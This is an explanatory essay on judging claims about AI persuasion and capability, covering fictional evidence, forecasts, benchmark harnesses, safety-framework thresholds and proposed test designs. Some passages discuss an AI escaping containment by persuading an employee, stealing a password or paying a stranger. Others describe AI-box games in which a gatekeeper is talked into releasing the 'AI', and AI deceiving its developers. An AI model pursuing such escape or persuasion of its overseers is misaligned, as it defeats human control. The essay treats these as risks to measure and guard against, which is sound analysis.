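Expectations can also make people more trusting. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) told each participant that a chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Everyone then talked with the same kind of system, but those who expected it to care found it more trustworthy and more effective. The study used a sentence of instructions rather than a film, but the result suggests that a story about a kind machine could make people less careful, just as a frightening one could make them more careful. Fiction might also make people cautious about the wrong things. Cave and colleagues suggest that picturing AI as robots could lead people to worry about armed machines and overlook biased software.

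Evidence that fiction influences the people who build and govern AI is mostly anecdotal. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the researcher Beth Singler says that dystopian stories, mostly written by and for young white men, directly influence AI researchers. Kanta Dihal adds that a US Navy report referred to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which Asimov invented as a storytelling device. In May 2024, Altman posted the word "her" on the day OpenAI demonstrated a more natural speaking voice for ChatGPT. This shows that he had the film *Her* in mind, but not that it changed what OpenAI built.

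### Why a detailed story feels likely

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, argues that people shouldn't use films as starting points for thinking about AI, even if they know the films are fiction. (Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, trace the term to a talk he gave in 2003.) He argues this partly because writers choose events that are entertaining. He quotes Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, although this may be much more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots.

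Correcting for that bias wouldn't be enough, because a novelist has to choose one course of events, down to details such as what the hero is holding. A forecaster can give a 30% chance to one outcome and 20% to another, or admit to having no idea.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection is to taking the question from fiction. Each bit of evidence halves the number of equally plausible possibilities, so picking out one future from a million takes about 20 bits. He treats the world of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, as a possibility that would take 100 bits to establish. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will do that has skipped the first 98 bits, which are nearly all the work of forecasting, and is debating the last two as if only four possibilities were left.

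People who reason from fiction treat a film like a historical case, even though they don't believe it happened. When someone brings up very intelligent AI, they point out that it led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Yudkowsky once caught himself doing something similar. He defended a character in a novel by saying that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about the abilities of someone who didn't exist.

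Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message* a year later. By his own standard, the story is evidence only of how he imagines a fast mind. But he stated its moral separately, so titotal could argue with it and ignore the plot.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in experiments how detail can mislead. In their best-known example, from 1983, they described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most people judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations, and another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group gave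 the higher figure, although its scenario required an additional event. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the scenario easier to believe.

This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy, and a plot about an escaping AI is an easy way to fall into it. Suppose the AI must try to leave, reach an employee, persuade that employee, avoid notice and find somewhere else to run. If each step has a 70% chance and the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is:

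0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.17

Each step is more likely than not, but the story as a whole has only about one chance in six.

### What scenarios are good for

The same arithmetic can make a danger look smaller than it is. The steps may not be independent, since an AI that can persuade an employee is probably also good at avoiding notice. If the first step has a 70% chance and each later one has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is 46%. Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for multiplying many cautious estimates until the answer is tiny.

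The AI might also have other ways out. Suppose it could persuade an employee, steal a password or pay a stranger for help, and each of these routes has a 17% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83) = about 43%

These routes aren't fully independent either, because in all three the AI has to try to leave and have somewhere to run. If they share those two steps and differ in the other three, the chance of escape falls to about 35%. So someone can reasonably doubt every scenario of AI escape they have read and still think escape fairly likely, but they would need to explain which routes remain possible and how much those routes have in common.

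Scenarios are most useful for making predictions specific enough to dispute. Writing one requires saying who does what, in which month and with which resources, so readers can challenge a particular step. Anyone who doubts *AI 2027* can point to the supply of chips, or to experiments that can't run 50 times faster. The bare statement that AI will soon be very powerful is much harder to argue about usefully.

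A scenario can also show which assumption matters most. In the escape example, an AI certain to persuade the employee would raise the chance of escape by that route only from 17% to 24%, because the other four steps would still have to happen. If the AI could never reach an employee, the chance would be zero. For influence on the general public, Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is.

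### Role-play

Yudkowsky also tested persuasion with a game. In 2002 he played the part of an AI confined to a computer, while another person played a gatekeeper who could let it out. They typed to each other for at least two hours. His first two opponents had both been sure they would refuse, but both let him out. He then played three more games for larger sums of money, won one and lost two, and stopped.

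He has never published the transcripts, so nobody else can tell what persuaded the gatekeepers. They may have found an argument within the game convincing, or they may have decided that letting him win would make people take AI risk more seriously, a reason that wouldn't apply to releasing a real AI. Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. His opponents were also volunteers already interested in the subject.

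The games count against the claim that a conversation could never change the mind of a sensible person who had firmly decided to refuse. But a human won them, so they aren't direct evidence about machines. The gatekeepers also had little at stake, whereas a real gatekeeper who gave in might lose their job or endanger other people.

In tabletop exercises based on *AI 2027*, participants act out how the world might respond as AI advances. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, whose author has run several of these exercises, describes a point at which AI beats people at all remote work and makes AI research 100 times faster. The players must then decide how persuasive the AI is, and the author thinks most of them set the level too low.

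He gives no data for this impression, but it shows what kind of evidence these exercises can produce. The players decide how persuasive the AI is, so the game can't show how persuasive a real AI would be. If they decide that it can win over a president and it then takes control of the government, they have learned what follows from their own assumption. An organiser could learn more by recording what each group chose and replaying the same crisis with a less persuasive AI. If the government fell both times, the AI didn't need the extra persuasiveness to bring it down.

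### Altman's prediction

Unlike a story, a forecast can turn out to be wrong if it is clear enough. In a post of 25 October 2023, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, Altman predicted superhuman persuasion and ended by suggesting that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". The following week, Lee's *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (2023) reported the post as a warning.

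The post gives no date and defines none of its terms, so the result depends on what "superhuman persuasion" means:

| Meaning | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Moves people more than experts do in typed conversation | Happened, in experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 |
| Does so at human speed and message length | A tie with coached debaters |
| Convinces almost anyone to act against their own interests | No evidence that it has happened |

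The human experts in the first row included four world debating champions. The third row shows how OpenAI described superhuman persuasion in its safety framework two months after Altman's post.

He also predicted that superhuman persuasion would come "well before" superhuman general intelligence. On the first meaning, superhuman persuasion has a date, but there is no agreed date for superhuman general intelligence, so nobody can yet measure the gap. The order was fairly likely in any case, because machines have usually surpassed people at particular skills first, as they did at chess and Go. His prediction of strange outcomes is so vague that almost anything would fit it.

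By October 2025, Altman was worried about a different risk, that AI models might take over the world by accident. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, he said that if everyone talks to one model and it keeps learning from them, it might subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people "pretty hard to persuade", and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

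Cowen's experience is relevant to a single teacher with a class, but less so to a source that hundreds of millions of people consult every day. Altman's new worry would also be harder to check than his old prediction. If everybody's views drifted in the same direction, a contest between AI and human persuaders wouldn't detect it, and there would be no unaffected group for comparison.

### Forecasts with a record

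Experts' forecasts about AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to justify.

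A low probability from a respected panel does not prove that a capability is far away. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave it 8.6% on average, and "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record on other subjects, gave it 2.3%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen.

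The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, has graded the parts of *AI 2027* that cover 2025. It found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of the descriptive predictions were roughly on schedule. For example, if the scenario had a test score rising from 50 to 90, a rise to 76 would count as 65%. The project was grading its own work, though it did report that progress was slower than predicted. If that pace continues, what the scenario places at the end of 2027 would arrive around the spring of 2029.

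The grades cover the least dramatic part of the story. They are evidence that the authors understand the near future of AI fairly well, but the endings depend on later steps that nobody can grade yet, including whether AI deceives its developers and whether governments intervene. Accurate forecasts of test scores are little evidence that the forecasts of those later steps are right.

A prediction can come true early and still reveal little about AI's ability to persuade. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario from 2021, Kokotajlo expected AI to match expert humans in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Meta's program Cicero finished in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. But *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found that Cicero won mainly by planning its moves well, and that it was still weak at persuading and deceiving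 the other players.

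## How to test a claim of superhuman ability or extreme efficiency

Cicero's success at Diplomacy looked like evidence of persuasive skill until researchers separated its talking from its planning. Anyone testing a claim about AI should plan for this kind of separation before collecting data. These seven steps cover most of what can go wrong:

1. State the claim as a number and name the resource. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports on a test made of puzzle games, shows how much this matters. A human player cost about $12.78 per game in fees, but only 0.067 cents if we count just the electricity it would take to power a brain. An AI that costs $1 per game is therefore either 13 times cheaper than a person or 1,500 times more expensive.
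2. Name the human comparator and its tools. Say who the people are, what they earn for doing well and what they may use. If experts have AI assistance at work, they should have it in the test too.
3. Choose an outcome that matters outside the test, such as a signature instead of a rating, or working software instead of lines of code.
4. Get the best performance the model can give. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. Testers should also get the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, because a refusal is evidence about safeguards and not about ability.
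5. Measure the whole process, from the request to a usable result, including failed attempts, human checking and repairs. Decide beforehand how to score cheating, which can change an estimate more than twentyfold.
6. Test transfer and persistence by repeating the test with other people and tasks, and by returning months later.
7. Write down in advance which result would count against the claim, and publish the plan. Otherwise supporters can blame any failure on poor prompting, and sceptics can dismiss any success as an easy test.

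The first step affects all the others. The AI that beat expert debaters only tied with them when limited to human speed, so a test of its skill and a test of its speed would have produced different results.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much the harness can change a result. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize ran Astra on the same private games with two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day:

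| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, for $38,166 | 98.0%, for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

The harnesses differ in what the model keeps between requests. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

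An earlier OpenAI model had the same problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the model's output to a sixth of its previous amount.

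Both of Astra's scores are valid. The 62.7% shows how Astra compares with other models in the same minimal software, and the 99.9% shows what it can do with features that any OpenAI customer can switch on. The 99.9% matters more for judging danger, because someone misusing the model would switch those features on too.

It is a mistake to compare scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. A harness from Nvidia took a rival model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2% to clearing every level, so model rankings on this test partly reflect which harness each model used.

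Outsiders can also check less of the work behind the higher score. ARC Prize can read the notes Astra writes in the Standard harness, but not the reasoning the Provider Adapter preserves.

### Common errors

An early attempt to measure AI persuasion contains some of the most common errors. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic had people rate their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it of about 250 words, and then rate their agreement again. The 56 claims were on subjects about which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Newer Claude models were more persuasive than older ones, and the strongest, Claude 3 Opus, wrote arguments that were about as persuasive as those written by people.

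This was a reasonable start, but the study probably understated what the models could do. Anthropic averaged the results of four prompts, whereas a propagandist would use only the best one. The most persuasive prompt let the model make up facts. The control was also limited. Anthropic checked that people didn't change their minds about facts such as the freezing point of water, which shows that they weren't answering at random but doesn't measure the drift in ratings of unfamiliar policies that an active control would reveal.

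AI judges are cheaper than people but aren't a reliable substitute for them. When Anthropic had models score the arguments, the scores didn't correlate well with people's judgements. Anthropic suggested that models might favour their own writing or agree too readily with any argument. Simulated listeners are likewise useful only for choosing which messages to test on people.

A weak human baseline makes an AI look better than it is. In Anthropic's persuasion study, the human writers were ordinary participants who could win a bonus for the most persuasive argument. The finding that the AI was "as persuasive as humans" therefore compared it only with those participants, and Anthropic noted that experts might have been more persuasive than either.

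Self-reported figures are hard to interpret when the company doesn't explain how it got them. OpenAI's launch post gave Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. Two Stanford researchers found that OpenAI hadn't published the number of test questions. With 24 questions, 4.2% would mean one error, and the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 21%. With 1,000 questions, the true rate would probably be between 3% and 5.5%.

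Selective publication can inflate a score even if every run is conducted honestly. If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, a company that runs the test four times and publishes the best result will, on average, report about 3 points more than the model's true average. The Stanford researchers call re-running tests until the number improves "benchmaxxing". Others told journalists that scores often change just before a launch for ordinary reasons, and one suggested that companies should explain any revision. ARC Prize avoided the problem by publishing all twelve of its results for Astra, including the unflattering ones.

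The easiest error to make after a very high score is to assume that the ability extends beyond what was tested. The Next Web reports that OpenAI declared that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) had arrived, based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize declined to draw that conclusion because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and most real situations don't. A perfect score on these games would not show that a model could run a company or calm an angry customer.

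### What counts as crossing a threshold

Companies and regulators need to decide when a model's persuasive power calls for extra precautions. Their current rules differ in what they count and in who makes the judgement:

| Rules | What they cover | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | No persuasion category | n/a |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) | Models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, with severe harm as a reasonable result | Google |
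| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Risks from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | The developer, normally with outside evaluators |

According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" on its persuasion scale when it stopped testing specifically for persuasion. OpenAI now relies partly on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and on restricting their use for political campaigning and lobbying. These measures respond to how people use a model, so no experimental result about persuasion would cross a threshold in the updated system. The Frontier Governance Framework, which has manipulation tiers, is a separate framework.

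News coverage can be misleading on this point. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still lists persuasion among the framework's categories. The list could change again, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes its manipulation threshold as "exploratory" and gives no numbers, but its wording implies a test with four parts. Testers would first choose a high-stakes context, such as an election. They would then randomly assign people either to talk with the model repeatedly or to use the sources they would have without generative AI, because Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI. Next, they would look for large changes in both beliefs and behaviour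 across most kinds of people. Finally, they would need to show that the model could reach enough people, or important enough people, to cause severe harm.

Google DeepMind (2026) describes a randomised experiment that can test the middle two parts. It compares a model with a non-AI baseline and measures behaviour as well as attitudes. Testing the last part requires calculating reach, which an experiment with volunteers can't do. On present evidence, AI's effect on opinions in typed conversations looks systematic, but nobody has shown that it leads to severe harm.

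The EU code applies to the most advanced models and is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. It doesn't set a number either. Each developer has to define its own risk tiers, justify them and estimate when its models will reach the next one. The code names two groups, large populations and decision-makers, which would need different tests. A developer could study large populations with randomised experiments and an estimate of reach, but for decision-makers it would need something like an exercise in which real officials use an AI adviser that has a hidden aim.

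The glossary of *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also requires "external validity", meaning that the results are a fair guide to what the model does outside the test. This is difficult for persuasion because finding out whether a changed opinion lasts can take most of a year, while the code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations.

### "This model can talk anyone into anything"

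The claim that a model can persuade nearly anyone to do anything is easy to test safely, because "anything" includes harmless requests. If the model can't get nearly everyone to do something harmless that they don't want to do, the claim is false.

The claim first needs a number. For example, it could mean that within two weeks, using only conversation, the model can get at least 95% of adults to do something they firmly refuse to do at the start. A suitable request is to give up money for no good reason. Each participant receives £200 and a secret code, and keeps the money only if they haven't revealed the code after two weeks. They know that someone will try to persuade them to reveal the code.

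| Part of the test | Choice |
|---|---|
| Sample | 900 adults chosen at random from the population, in three equal groups |
| Comparators | Skilled human persuaders who may consult an AI, and a partner who chats about neutral topics |
| Elicitation | A version of the model without safeguards that block persuasion, trained on conversations with a separate group |
| Forbidden methods | Payment, threats and invented emergencies |
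| Outcome | Whether the participant reveals the code |
| Result against the claim | Fewer than 270 of the 300 people assigned to the AI reveal it |

If the true success rate were 95%, a result below 270 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests. People who ignore the AI's messages count as failures, because "anyone" includes people who don't want to talk. For the same reason, the researchers should report how many invited people refused to take part.

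Researchers should compare a high success rate with the other groups' results. If the human persuaders also got the code from nine people in ten, the request was too easy. The researchers should then repeat the test with different requests, such as publishing a letter in support of a politician the participant dislikes. Six months later, they could ask participants whether they still think they made the right choice.

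Even a perfect result would not prove the claim. If all 300 people revealed the code, as many as 1% of the population might still resist, which is 500,000 people in a country with 50 million adults. Success with £200 at stake also would not show that the model could talk people into a crime.

A failure would refute the claim without showing that the model is safe. If only 2% of people gave in, an attacker who tried the same approach on 50 employees would still have a 64% chance of persuading at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A real attacker could also use the methods that the test forbids.

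### "This AI team works 100 times faster than a human team"

Google's framework is a starting point for testing claims about speed. A model meets one of its thresholds if it can fully automate the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at comparable "all-inclusive costs". Without the cost condition, a company could achieve speed by using an enormous amount of computation.

In the claim about the AI team, "faster" should mean less time from receiving a project to delivering a result the customer accepts, so doing more projects at the same time doesn't count.

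| Part of the test | Choice |
|---|---|
| Sample | 30 projects chosen at random from work a company already plans to do |
| Comparator | An experienced team that knows the company's systems and has its usual tools, including AI |
| Budget | About the same total cost for both teams |
| Outcome | Time until specialists who don't know which team did the work accept it |
| Persistence | Whether the result still works three months later |
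| Result against the claim | The 95% interval for the overall speed-up lies entirely below 100 |

Both teams do every project separately. This is expensive, but the company needs the work anyway, and a real hundredfold gain would be worth far more than the test costs. Choosing projects at random prevents anyone from picking only work that suits AI.

Suppose the human team takes three months, or about 2,184 hours, to get a project accepted. To be 100 times faster, the AI team would have to do it in 22 hours. If the AI finishes an attempt in 10 hours, it may look 218 times faster. But if checking takes another 40 hours and half the attempts fail, an accepted result takes an average of 100 hours:

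(10 + 40) / 0.5 = 100

The AI team is then about 22 times faster. That would still be extraordinary, but it is far from the claim.

The way researchers average the results can matter even more. Suppose two projects each take the human team 100 days. The AI team finishes the first in half a day, which is 200 times faster, and the second in 50 days, which is twice as fast, because it has to wait for laboratory results. Overall, the AI team is only about 4 times faster, since it needs 50.5 days for work that took people 200. The slow project limits the total speedup, which is Amdahl's law applied to a set of projects instead of the steps of one. Yet the average of the two ratios is 101, which seems to confirm the claim. The test should therefore compare total times and count any project the AI team never finishes as taking at least the full time allowed.

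A company might say it doesn't care about the slow projects because it would give them to people. That is a reasonable business plan, but it supports a narrower claim about a particular kind of project, and the company should name that kind before the test.

### When nobody can run the full test

Some claims are too dangerous to test completely. Researchers shouldn't try to persuade real officials to start a war, for example, and Anthropic said in 2024 that testing AI disinformation campaigns on the public would risk unacceptable harm. Persuasion is harder to test safely than computer hacking, because testers can build a copy of a network and attack it but have no comparable copy of a person.

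Harmless substitutes such as the secret code can show part of what a model can do. Organisations can also learn from near misses, which the EU code defines as cases where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. For example, an employee who almost shared a password after talking with an AI can provide useful evidence if they can report it without getting into trouble.

Developers may have to act before the evidence is complete. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and continued testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company had concluded by 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, the less secure work would have continued for several more weeks.

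But "cannot rule out" is a poor rule on its own, because nobody can rule out an ability that they have hardly studied. A developer could take precautions against everything, or could avoid them by never looking for the ability. Choosing a specific warning sign in advance is better. For persuasion, this might be a model that gets the secret code from one person in ten when human experts get it from one in a hundred.

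A rough calculation can help with choosing the precautions. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *L* the loss it would cause and *f* the fraction of that loss a precaution would prevent, then the precaution is worth taking if it costs less than:

*p* × *f* × *L*

Suppose an AI adviser has a 1 in 1,000 chance of talking an official into a £10 billion mistake. If requiring a second official's approval would halve the expected loss, the requirement is worth up to £5 million. The probability is a guess, but if it could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the requirement is worth between £500,000 and £50 million. It is clearly worthwhile if it costs £100,000, but this risk alone clearly doesn't justify withdrawing a product at a cost of £1 billion. The exact probability matters only for precautions with costs in between. Monitoring may be one of these, since Constantin puts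 the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

Google recommends only moderately strict security for models that reach its manipulation threshold, reasoning that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. This argument is more convincing for a campaign aimed at millions of voters, which journalists and opponents would have time to notice, than for an adviser who influences one official in private. A second approver, a delay before irreversible decisions and advice from a source that doesn't use the same AI would all help protect the official, whether the AI was extremely persuasive or merely trusted.
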